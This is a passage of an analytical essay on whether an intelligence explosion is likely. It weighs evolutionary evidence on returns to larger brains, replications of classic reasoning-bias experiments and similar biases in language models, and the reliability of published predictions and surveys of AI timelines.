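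In 2018, Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner modelled why selection favoured larger brains. They calculated how a woman should divide her energy between brain, body and reproduction over her life when she faces different kinds of challenge. Their model best reproduced human brain and body sizes when 60% of the challenges were ecological, such as finding food, 30% involved cooperation and 10% involved competition between groups. Competition between individuals was unimportant. If they are right, sexual selection and status did not inflate the returns to better brains much, which supports Yudkowsky's argument. But they also suggested that culture strongly promoted brain growth, which supports a rival explanation.

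In an experiment published in 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children and chimpanzees did equally well on physical problems, such as tracking hidden objects, comparing quantities and choosing tools. On social problems, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze, the children succeeded about 74% of the time and the apes about 35%.

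Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have a special ability to learn from others, which develops before their other abilities pull ahead of those of apes. The test compares children whose brains are still developing with many older apes, so adult humans may still reason about the physical world better than chimpanzees. The results suggest that much of the gap between adult humans and chimpanzees depends on what children later learn.

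### Culture as a gain that may not recur

*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* explains why learning from others matters so much. When other animals die, nearly everything they learned is lost, and they pass on improvements only through their genes. People also pass on part of what they have learned, so each generation can build on what the last one knew.

A short calculation illustrates the effect. Suppose each generation discovers one unit of knowledge and passes on a fraction f of everything it knows. Total knowledge then settles at

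1 / (1 − f)

When f is 0, each generation has only its own unit of knowledge. When f is 0.9, the total levels off at 10 units, and when f is 0.99, at 100. A small improvement in learning, from 90% to 99% of what the previous generation knew, makes the species ten times as knowledgeable even though nobody has become more inventive. When f is 1, nothing is lost, so knowledge grows by one unit every generation without limit, and better memory can't add more.

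In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that language and cultural evolution seem to have come from several modest improvements to the brain rather than from a clearly different architecture. Evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains would influence his view.

If culture explains most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees, better brains explain less of it. Yudkowsky compares this to a portfolio whose total return is known, where the more of the return came from shares, the less can have come from bonds. To surpass humans as much as humans surpass chimpanzees, an AI system might then need both a better brain and another change as important as culture.

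*Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) applies the same criticism to Moore's law. Engineers' genes hardly changed over the last century, but their education, machines and software did, so it is a mistake to treat past progress as the work of unchanging human brains.

Yudkowsky replies that brains and culture depend on each other. Chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly between their brains would probably still not understand linear algebra, even after a million years. He also doubts that people have obtained most of the possible gain from sharing knowledge. He suggests we may be only 1% past the threshold, since we cannot copy a complete skill from one brain to another or make a thousand copies of Einstein who share their thoughts, both of which AI systems could do.

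He admits that the first 1% might be worth more than the other 99%. A thousand individuals who can accumulate a little knowledge might achieve more than 100 million who can accumulate none, even if a thousand perfect sharers could not beat 100 million ordinary people. But he asks why the printing press, a later improvement in communication, seems to have led to larger returns than speech or writing. The example is weak because the Industrial Revolution began about three centuries after the press and had many other causes.

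Another supposed threshold is generality. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, any mind at human level can understand anything that can be understood, so no superintelligence is possible. Yudkowsky finds this less convincing than the argument from culture, because many people try to learn linear algebra and fail. A mind that could redesign how it represents problems would be more general than ours.

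Yudkowsky's broader answer is that every improvement happens only once, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice. He is willing to believe that our ancestors crossed important thresholds, but not that a species as young as ours has crossed all of them. This is a good reason to expect further gains, but it doesn't show how large or how far apart they are. He also says that growth records can hardly confirm or refute claims about one-time gains.

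The timing suggests that culture played a large role. In the last 10,000 years, people went from stone tools to spacecraft while their brains got no larger and probably shrank. Evolution first had to produce brains capable of this, but the rapid increase in human power came later and cannot be attributed to further improvements to the brain.

### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a different objection in his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*. He points out that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill at science or technology, and that a trait can change very suddenly when selection begins to favour it or affects it by accident. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the post as revisiting some of Hanson's old arguments and adding new ones.

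*Continuing the takeoffs debate* divides his argument into two claims. The first is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had always selected for the ability to accumulate culture. The second is that AI developers, unlike evolution, will always select for whatever makes their systems more capable. Developers should therefore find the useful intermediate stages that evolution skipped, and AI progress should be smoother.

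The first claim would be right if some simple changes could have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture but would have given them too little advantage for the changes to spread. Herrmann's results fit this, since the apes did worst on the abilities that culture requires. But nobody knows which genetic changes would have been enough, or whether they would have worked separately.

Yudkowsky replied to Christiano in 2021 that evolution, whatever it was selecting for, found a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain that generalised from making hand axes and outwitting rivals to building nuclear plants. He concluded that changes with such wide effects must be possible. He conceded that gradient descent might reach broad competence by another path, but said that Christiano had given no evidence for his prediction of a particular smooth path.

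Both men are partly right. The human case shows that a small change in design can eventually have enormous effects, but not that developers will make such a change suddenly. If incomplete versions of the change are useful, companies have a reason to build and sell them first. Christiano's objection therefore weakens predictions of a sudden jump more than predictions of high returns, because high returns could also produce rapid growth through many small steps.

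Yudkowsky's 2013 paper makes a related prediction about engineering. If engineers took 80 years to build an AI system as intelligent as *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished to see them take another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*, because evolution spent hundreds of millions of years on the first stage and less than two million on the second. He calls human intelligence "the icing on top of the cake that is chimpanzee intelligence". The prediction assumes that engineers would build something like a real *Homo erectus*. He accepts that the last stage could be much harder if they matched its performance by other methods.

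### Why only one species dominates

Yudkowsky thinks that diminishing returns to better brains would have left several intelligent species with similar abilities. If complex grammar had been far harder to evolve than simple speech, chimpanzees should have had time to evolve simple speech while our ancestors were still evolving grammar. He contrasts intelligence with poison. Millions of species are poisonous, and none has become dominant by having far better poison than the rest.

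The comparison holds only if chimpanzees were under similar pressure to become more intelligent, and they probably weren't. Forest apes that gain little from larger brains will not evolve them, however easy the next improvement is.

Our ancestors also had near-equals until recently. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours and died out only about 40,000 years ago. *Homo floresiensis* and the small-brained *Homo naledi* also lived at the same time as early members of our species or their close relatives. Today's gap between humans and other animals is therefore partly the result of extinctions. Modern humans may have caused some of these by taking territory and food, and they could now stop any other species from becoming a technological rival. Arriving first would then produce a large lead, even if the returns to better brains were diminishing.

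Elsewhere in the same paper, Yudkowsky gives another reason hominins could keep their lead over chimpanzees, and it does not depend on returns. A poorer country can catch up by importing useful knowledge, as China did, but chimpanzees could not acquire useful genes from hominins. Without such transfer, a lead can persist or grow under many rates of return.

### What one lineage can show about r

Calculating r from this record requires knowing how much selection for intelligence took place, and when. Brain volume rose from about 900 millilitres in *Homo erectus* to 1,400 in *Homo sapiens*. If volume measures ability, which is a generous assumption, then ability grew by 0.64 of a doubling in 1.8 million years. The table shows that figure divided by the growth in cumulative selection under three assumptions.

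| Assumption about selection for intelligence | Doublings of cumulative selection | r |
|---|---|---|
| Constant since the first neurons, 600 million years ago | 0.004 | about 150 |
| Constant, but starting at the split from chimpanzees | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Constant since the first neurons, then 1,000 times stronger in the last 1.8 million years | 2.0 | 0.3 |

Yudkowsky raises the possibility of a thousandfold increase as a challenge to his own view. The same skulls can thus imply either a feedback loop that accelerates sharply or one that slows down from the start. Measuring the skulls more accurately would not help decide between the two, because nearly all the uncertainty is about the effort rather than the result.

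The acceleration that Püschel and colleagues found is ambiguous in the same way. Either each improvement made the next one easier, or selection for intelligence intensified. Yudkowsky prefers the second explanation and says that returns may have been merely linear. But if selection intensified, returns could also have been diminishing. His only remaining argument against that is the one about weak mutations, which is consistent with useful mutations having become rarer.

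Neanderthals are close to a second case of brain growth. Their line separated from ours more than half a million years ago, and brains then grew in both lines, which makes it less likely that the last stage of growth was a unique accident. But the two species are far from independent tests, because they inherited the same kind of already large brain and lived in similar ways.

The evolutionary record counts against two extreme claims, that hominins needed exponentially larger brains for each gain in intelligence and that selection hit a limit just above the level of a chimpanzee. It is not evidence of what happens above human level, so we have to judge whether there is room for improvement there from how well people actually think.

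## Experiments on human reasoning errors as evidence of room above human ability

Psychologists have found many simple problems that most people get wrong in the same way. Yudkowsky argues that a well-designed mind would not make these errors, so the brain's algorithms must be far from optimal. If so, a machine that reached human level could keep improving without slowing down there.

He concedes in a footnote that this is an impression he formed over years of reading, and that there is "no one single study that conveys, or properly should convey, a strong conclusion". The argument is hard to check because it relies on many results taken together, each of which has critics.

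Yudkowsky also gives an argument that doesn't depend on psychology. Nobody knows of a reason why intelligence should suddenly become much harder to improve just above the level humans happen to have reached. This makes a barrier there unlikely, but it doesn't show how far above us the limit is.

### How much depends on the psychology

*Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, 2012) lists seven advantages that machines could have over people. Machines could use more computing power, communicate faster, perform more sequential steps in the same time, copy themselves, edit their own code and share goals with their copies. The seventh advantage, better reasoning, is the only one that relies on research into human biases. Even if people reasoned perfectly, a program as able as a good engineer could still run a thousand copies of itself.

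Yudkowsky's own estimate of human inefficiency also has little to do with biases. He multiplies seven billion people by the number of signals in each brain per second and gets about 10²⁶ operations a second for all of humanity, equivalent to 100 billion H100 chips. He says science gets only a tiny part of this because most people aren't scientists, and those who are must sleep, deal with bureaucracy and spend years learning what others already know. If one person in 100,000 worked on AI research for a third of the time, the total would fall to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations a second, even before counting reasoning errors. That is roughly 300,000 H100s, which a large company can buy.

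The bias experiments matter mainly for the claim that machines could think better than people, as opposed to faster or in greater numbers.

### Four classic experiments

In 1966 the psychologist Peter Wason devised a task with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. Which cards must you turn over to check that every card with a vowel has an even number on its other side? The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel with an odd number would break the rule. Most people choose A and 4, or A alone. Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird pooled four early experiments and found that only 5 of 128 people had chosen the right pair.

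Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the Linda problem in 1983. Linda is 31, studied philosophy, cares about social justice and has taken part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked people whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second option cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of people chose it. Tversky and Kahneman thought people were judging how well each description fitted a stereotype. *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* reports a correlation of 0.98 between the average rankings for probability and for fit.

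Doctors make a similar mistake about medical tests. In 1978 Ward Casscells and colleagues asked 60 doctors and medical students how likely someone who tests positive for a disease is to have it. The disease affects one person in 1,000, and the test wrongly gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. If the test catches every real case, it gives one correct positive result and about 50 false ones among 1,000 people, so the answer is about 2%. Only 11 of the 60 gave that answer, and 27 said 95%. They ignored the base rate, which is how common the disease is among everyone tested.

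The fourth effect is anchoring, in which a number that people have just considered pulls their estimates towards it. In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below the number it showed. People then estimated the percentage, and the median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

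### Which results replicate

Many famous results in psychology have failed to replicate, so it matters whether these ones do. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), tested 13 effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples. The table shows some of their results. Effect sizes are differences between two groups, measured in standard deviations.

| Effect | Original size | Size in the replication | Samples with a significant effect |
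|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring (four questions) | 0.93 | 1.17 to 2.42 | 100% |
| Framing the same outcomes as gains or losses | 1.13 | 0.60 | 86% |
| Gambler's fallacy | 0.69 | 0.61 | 83% |
| Sunk costs | 0.23 | 0.27 | 50% |
| Seeing money increases support for the social system | 0.80 | −0.02 | 3% |

The errors of judgement survived, though framing lost about half its size. The effect of seeing money, which is not a reasoning error, disappeared.

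The anchoring result is less clear evidence of error than its size suggests. Klein and colleagues presented the anchors as facts. People told that more than 100 babies are born in the United States each day guessed 3,200 on average, while those told that the number is below 50,000 guessed 26,700. The true figure is around 10,000. But someone who hears "fewer than 50,000" may sensibly assume that the speaker chose a limit fairly near the truth. Part of the shift could therefore be reasonable inference, which might also explain why the effect was larger than in the original study.

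*Many Labs 2* (2018), a larger project with 15,305 people in 125 samples, included a test of anchoring with an uninformative number. People estimated the sales of a smartphone whose model name contained either a high or a low number, and the number made almost no difference to their estimates. Anchoring seems to happen only when people have considered the number as a possible answer, as they did with Tversky and Kahneman's wheel.

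Neither project included the other three experiments. The doctors' problem held up in a smaller test in 2014, when Arjun Manrai and colleagues found that only 14 of 61 people answered it correctly. Kahneman and Tversky's original studies of base-rate neglect, from 1973, have been scrutinized less systematically. In *The Representativeness Heuristic Revisited*, Rahal (2024) approved a plan to repeat them online with about 800 people. One reviewer worried that such volunteers are no longer naive, because the typical participant in the reviewer's own sample had completed more than 1,700 online studies.

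### When different wording removes the error

Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist and long-standing critic of Kahneman and Tversky, argues that people reason well when they get information as counts of cases, the form they would meet in everyday life. In 1998 he and Ulrich Hoffrage gave diagnostic problems to 48 doctors. The doctors solved 10% of the problems that used percentages and 46% of those that used counts, such as "10 of every 1,000 women". *CogBias* (2026) cites evidence that counts also reduce base-rate neglect in language models.

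A 2017 meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found that counts raised the share of correct answers from about 4% to 24%, so about three quarters were still wrong.

Asking for counts also reduces the error in the Linda problem. In a similar case from 1983, Tversky and Kahneman asked people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. For 65% of people, the second answer was higher, which is impossible. When they asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% made this mistake.

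Critics have also suggested that people misread the Linda question, taking "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who isn't a feminist". Collins's *Debating the conjunction fallacy* describes an experiment that tested this. Each of 86 people saw only one of the two options, in a list of five statements that they ranked from most to least probable. The feminist bank teller got an average rank of 3.3 and the plain bank teller 4.4, so people still judged the narrower description more probable when the other option wasn't there to prompt the misreading.

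Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, combined both changes in a study of 1,032 people. Each person estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a single description. The average was 9.9 for "bank tellers" and 18.8 for "bank tellers and feminists". Changing "and" to the clearer "and are" made no difference. But the error did not appear in a parallel problem about James, a rebellious dropout from an artistic family. The average estimates for 100 men like him were 18.4 Republicans and 15.2 Republicans and artists, which is possible. The error therefore persists in the Linda problem despite both changes, but it is not a general failure to understand the word "and".

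Performance on the Wason task depends even more on its content. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox used cards that stood for people in a bar, with a drink on one side and an age on the other. The rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Nearly three quarters of 40 students correctly chose to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, while none solved the version with letters and numbers.

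Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in 1994 that even the usual wrong answer reflects a good strategy for testing everyday rules. Suppose you want to know whether a certain mushroom makes people ill. One person in ten eats it, and one in five is ill. You think it equally likely that the mushroom always causes illness or that eating it is unrelated to illness. The table gives the information you would expect to gain from questioning each kind of person under these assumptions. It also gives the share of people who chose the matching card in Oaksford and Chater's summary of 34 experiments.

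| Card | Matching person | Expected information (bits) | People who choose the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ate the mushroom | 0.61 | 89% |
| 4 | Is ill | 0.15 | 62% |
| 7 | Is healthy | 0.05 | 25% |
| K | Did not eat the mushroom | 0.01 | 16% |

The order is the same in both columns. Most healthy people never ate the mushroom, so asking them about it is usually a waste of time. In Wason's task, however, people apply this sensible habit to a problem it doesn't fit, because the rule covers only the four cards on the table and turning over the 4 cannot reveal an exception.

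All this weakens the view that the brain is badly designed, but it leaves some room for improvement. A system that always converted percentages into counts, and always noticed when a habit did not apply, would outperform most people on these problems. People can also learn to do this, so ordinary human brains can achieve part of this improvement.

### Errors as the price of cheap thinking

A biased method can be the best available when data are scarce. The expected squared error of an estimate is the square of its bias plus its variance, which measures how much the estimate varies from sample to sample. Suppose you must guess an average from measurements with a standard deviation of 10, and you have a rule of thumb that is always off by 3. The rule's squared error is 9. The average of n measurements has no bias and a variance of 100/n, so you need at least 12 measurements to beat the rule.

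In 2009, Victor DeMiguel and colleagues compared 14 sophisticated ways of choosing investments with dividing the money equally, and none of the 14 did consistently better across seven sets of data. They calculated that, with 25 assets, the standard method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat equal division. A more intelligent investor would face the same shortage of data. Where a simple rule is the best that anyone could use, there is no room for improvement, at least until someone finds more information.

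Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths (2020) extend this reasoning to the cost of thinking in *Resource-rational analysis*. They assume that people use the method with the highest value of

expected benefit of the answer − expected cost of the thinking

among the methods that a brain can run. A method that seems irrational when thinking is free may be the best choice when it takes time and effort.

Lieder and Griffiths explain anchoring by proposing that people start from the anchor and adjust their estimate step by step, stopping when another step is no longer worth the effort. Suppose the anchor is 100 units from the truth, each step removes a tenth of the remaining error, and the effort of a step counts as much as one unit of error. A step is then worth taking only while the remaining error is above 10, so it is best to stop after 22 steps, when the estimate is still off by 9.8 units in the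 direction of the anchor. If each step took a thousandth of the effort, it would be best to continue for 88 steps, which would leave an error of 0.009.

If a bias arises in this way, the brain's software is already good for the hardware it runs on, contrary to what Yudkowsky infers. A machine with more computing power could still do much better, and in this example it would need only four times as many steps. But Muehlhauser and Salamon already count computing power as a separate advantage, so treating the bias as further evidence of room above human ability would count that advantage twice.

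With this explanation, a theorist can make almost any behaviour look optimal by assuming the right amount of time and effort for thinking, unless independent experiments show how much it takes. The explanation also fits some errors poorly. People who fail the Wason task have plenty of time and only four cards to consider, so thinking a little more would take little effort. *CogBias* cites meta-analytic evidence that anchoring persists even when people receive a warning about it, although a warning does not reduce the effort of thinking.

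### Do fewer errors mean more ability?

The headroom argument also depends on a link between making fewer errors on puzzles and being better at research. None of the classic experiments tests that link, and evidence from people suggests that it is weak. In 2008 Keith Stanovich and Richard West reported seven studies in which susceptibility to many biases, including anchoring, framing and base-rate neglect, was unrelated to students' cognitive ability. If the most able students are about as biased as the rest, their greater ability comes mostly from something other than avoiding these biases.

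Forecasting tournaments test this more directly, because researchers can train people to avoid errors and then measure how well they predict real events. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, funded tournaments in which thousands of volunteers forecast political and economic events. One team gave a random selection of its forecasters less than an hour of training in habits such as starting from a base rate. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that the trained forecasters' scores were 6–11% better than the others' over four years. The scores were based on the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened. For someone who always gave the correct outcome a 55% chance, a 10% improvement would mean giving it 57%.

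This is a good result for an hour's training but a small gain in foresight. Ville Satopää and colleagues (2021) later found that the training worked mainly by reducing noise, the random scatter in people's judgements, and less by reducing bias. A machine could presumably remove far more of both than this training does. But the result is about predicting events, and discovering something new may depend much less on avoiding these errors.

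Board games provide much better evidence that human ability is not a natural stopping point. Magnus Carlsen reached the highest chess rating of any person, 2,882, in 2014. The best programs now have ratings above 3,600 on lists compiled from games between computers. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but taken at face value, the ratings imply that Carlsen at his best would score fewer than two points in 100 games against such a program.

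In March 2016, a version of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned entirely by playing against itself. In results published 19 months after the match, it won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee. Progress in Go did not slow down at the level of the best humans. Human players also had room to improve with the brains they already had. Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million professional moves played between 1950 and 2021 and found that players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared.

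Other games, such as checkers, leave less room above the best human players. Marion Tinsley, the leading checkers player of the twentieth century, lost only a handful of games in four decades. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly, so no machine could have beaten a player who made no mistakes. Researchers have to measure the room above human ability separately for each task, and nobody has a comparable proof or rating scale for scientific research.

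Chess also shows that brains are efficient at some things. Yudkowsky notes that Kasparov competed with Deep Blue while examining about two moves a second. He puts Deep Blue's speed at two billion a second, though the usual figure is 200 million. With either figure, Kasparov's pattern recognition made up for an enormous difference in search speed, and Yudkowsky himself calls this amazing computational efficiency.

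A very capable system can also make systematic errors. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even though human amateurs could easily beat their program. It led KataGo into a circular pattern of stones that KataGo misjudged, and a strong amateur then learned to beat KataGo the same way. A psychologist who tested KataGo only on such positions would conclude that it was a terrible player. People's failures on carefully chosen puzzles may be equally misleading about their general ability.

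### The same biases in language models

Language models learn from text that people wrote, and they have picked up some human errors, although Muehlhauser and Salamon expected machines to have an advantage in rationality. *CogBias* cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 neglected base rates and made the Linda error about as often as people do. *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise* (2025) found that language models often favored the more detailed story over the more probable one, and that personality descriptions influenced their answers even when the prompt stated the base rate.

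Newer reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested whether this makes them less biased. He used 30 short scenarios covering six biases: anchoring, framing, loss aversion, escalation of commitment, availability and confirmation. He compared reasoning models from four families with similar models that do not reason at length, and capped thinking at 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens (word fragments).

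More thinking did not reliably reduce bias in any of the models. Of the six biases, only anchoring went in the same direction as in humans, and the effect was large, at 1.89 standard deviations. When longer thinking changed the answers, it moved them further from the human pattern but did not make them more accurate. Models often thought for less time than the limit allowed, so Kraishan's test is weak evidence about what much longer thinking would do.

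These results fit poorly with the idea that a machine could remove a bias just by using more computation. In the step-by-step model of anchoring, extra thinking always brings the estimate closer to the truth, but a language model can use the extra tokens to elaborate on its first answer instead. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) raises the question of whether such patterns copy human responses or come from the way the models work. If the models copy them, better training data might remove them. If anchoring arises in any system that predicts an answer from its context, human anchoring is weaker evidence that the brain is badly designed.

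Language models also complicate Yudkowsky's argument that nothing should make progress harder at the human level. A system that learns by imitating people may improve more slowly around that level, because its examples contain little that is better than the best human work. AlphaGo Zero got past that limit by learning from the results of its own games. Developers can train language models similarly on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but this is much harder in fields where only slow experiments or expert judgement can show whether an idea is right.

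## Reasoning errors in the forecasts themselves

Nobody can yet check a forecast of an intelligence explosion against the event, so its value depends partly on how well the forecaster reasons, which research on biases can also help us judge. The direction of each error matters, because some make an explosion seem too likely or too close, and others make it seem too unlikely or too distant.

### Detailed scenarios and late projects

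Forecasts of an intelligence explosion are often stories. For example, a company automates its research with an AI system, which rewrites its own code, then acquires more computers and designs better chips. Each added event makes the whole story less likely to come true but can make it more convincing, as in the Linda experiment.

Professional forecasters make this error, which psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 analysts at a forecasting conference. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then break off relations. The typical estimate was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion followed by the break.

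The conjunction fallacy makes vivid accounts seem too likely, whether they describe an explosion or how AI will stall. The general claim that progress will somehow accelerate is less exposed to it, because better software, cheaper chips or more machine researchers might each be enough. But people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will happen. In an experiment Maya Bar-Hillel published in 1973, one bet was on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red, which has a 48% chance. Another was on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, which has a 52% chance. Most people preferred the first bet to one with a 50% chance, and preferred the 50% bet to the second. Someone could likewise overrate one detailed path to an explosion and underrate the combined chance of all the paths.

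The planning fallacy is the tendency to expect one's own project to take less time than similar projects have taken. In 1994 Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 56. When asked to assume everything would go as badly as possible, they still predicted 49 days.

The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI research, predicted that ten people would make a significant advance in a single summer. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines this and four other predictions in detail and finds that experts are generally overconfident.

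The planning fallacy leads people to predict dates that are too early, mainly when they are predicting their own work. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) note in *How We're Predicting AI* that managers are often good at estimating how long a project will take if they are not directly involved in it. An AI company's target date for its own automated researcher therefore needs a larger correction than an outsider's estimate. The fallacy affects the expected start of an explosion more than its expected speed, which doesn't depend on anyone's schedule.

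### Extrapolating growth as a straight line

Other experiments suggest that people underestimate exponential growth. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people series such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to continue the trend. Five steps later the series reaches about 22,000. In such tasks it was not unusual for two thirds of people to give less than a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth to them beforehand did not help.

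Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman (2009) found the same weakness in household finance. A $1,000 loan repaid in 12 equal monthly instalments totalling $1,200 has an annual interest rate of about 35%, because the borrower owes the full $1,000 only for the first month. The borrower may think the rate is 20%. Households that underestimated rates more also borrowed more and saved less.

Exponential growth bias makes AI progress seem slower than the trend implies. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it will be 3,125 times as large in five years. Someone who adds the first year's increase again each year will expect it to be 21 times as large.

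In laboratory studies of exponential growth bias, the extrapolated answer is correct only because the experimenter assumes that growth continues. Real growth may stop, so a forecaster who expects a chip shortage to slow it is not making an arithmetic mistake. The bias explains an underestimate only if the forecaster accepted the trend and then miscalculated where it led.

### Ninety-five published dates

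Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute had assembled. Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint if the source gave a range.

The predicted dates often differed by 50 years. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years in the future, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala conclude that nothing suggests experts add value in predicting the date.

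The disagreement is the strongest part of this evidence, because predictions 50 years apart can't all be nearly right. The comparison between experts and non-experts is weaker, because in samples this small, even a 20-percentage-point difference could be due to chance. The failed predictions are also a biased sample, because they include only dates that had passed by 2012 and leave out anyone who predicted a date far in the future.

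People who publish predictions may not be typical of their field. Most of the computer scientists Donald Michie surveyed in the 1970s did not expect human-level AI within about 40 years. The database appears to count his whole survey as one prediction.

Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do badly, because research on expert judgement finds that people predict well when they repeat the same task and quickly learn whether they were right. People predicting when AI will arrive can do neither. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind", meaning steady work whose pace people can estimate, from insight, which nobody can schedule. People who predict AI's arrival from Moore's law treat the whole problem as grind, often without arguing that no new insight is necessary.

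### How the wording of a question moves the answer

Surveys avoid relying on people who volunteer predictions, but the answers they get depend heavily on the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports AI Impacts' October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Some estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated the same for every occupation.

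Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in every edition it was more than 50 years later. The latest edition appeared in September 2026 and uses answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives its results.

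| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations. Before forecasting full automation, people asked about occupations considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and named a job that machines would take over late. Thinking about particular hard cases may have made full automation seem further away. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

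The format of the question also affects the forecast. In 2023 some researchers gave the year by which the chance would reach 50%, and others gave the chance for a fixed year. The 50% point for all tasks was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. The combined date also depends on the analyst. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that the analyst has to fit a curve to each person's few answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement.

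These effects show that many researchers have no settled date in mind, but not whether their answers are too early or too late. A difference of 20 years between two surveys may therefore reflect only their wording. Changes between editions that use the same wording are more informative. The median forecast for all tasks was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024, so these researchers have not kept predicting human-level AI the same number of years ahead.

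For the latest edition, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. According to Portfolio, researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences and in the journal from which AI Impacts took names. These researchers include many of the people who know most about current systems and who are also most exposed to the planning fallacy. Their underrepresentation may matter more as AI companies become more secretive.

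The 2023 survey also asked researchers how likely it was that an argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. The argument was that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median answer was about an even chance. But the median researcher gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of matching them at every task, and a 60% chance within 30 years. The answers are compatible, since faster technological progress need not produce vastly better AI so soon.

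### Panels that expected too little

Forecasts of near-term progress can be checked against results. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). In late 2025 it asked how well the best AI system would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

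That set had only 15 problems, so the score represents five correct answers, and one more or fewer would have changed it by about seven points. But the Institute had already found that experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% success, measured by the time they take a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

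The experts' longer forecast looks odd given their shorter one. They expected the length of tasks AI can do to grow by 1.9 hours in about eight months, but did not expect it to reach eight hours until 2030. If it kept growing by 1.9 hours every eight months, it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2028, the year the median superforecaster gave. If it kept doubling at the rate the experts expected for 2026, it would get there about a year earlier. The experts' date is later than even linear growth implies, so either they expected a marked slowdown or they did not compare their two answers.

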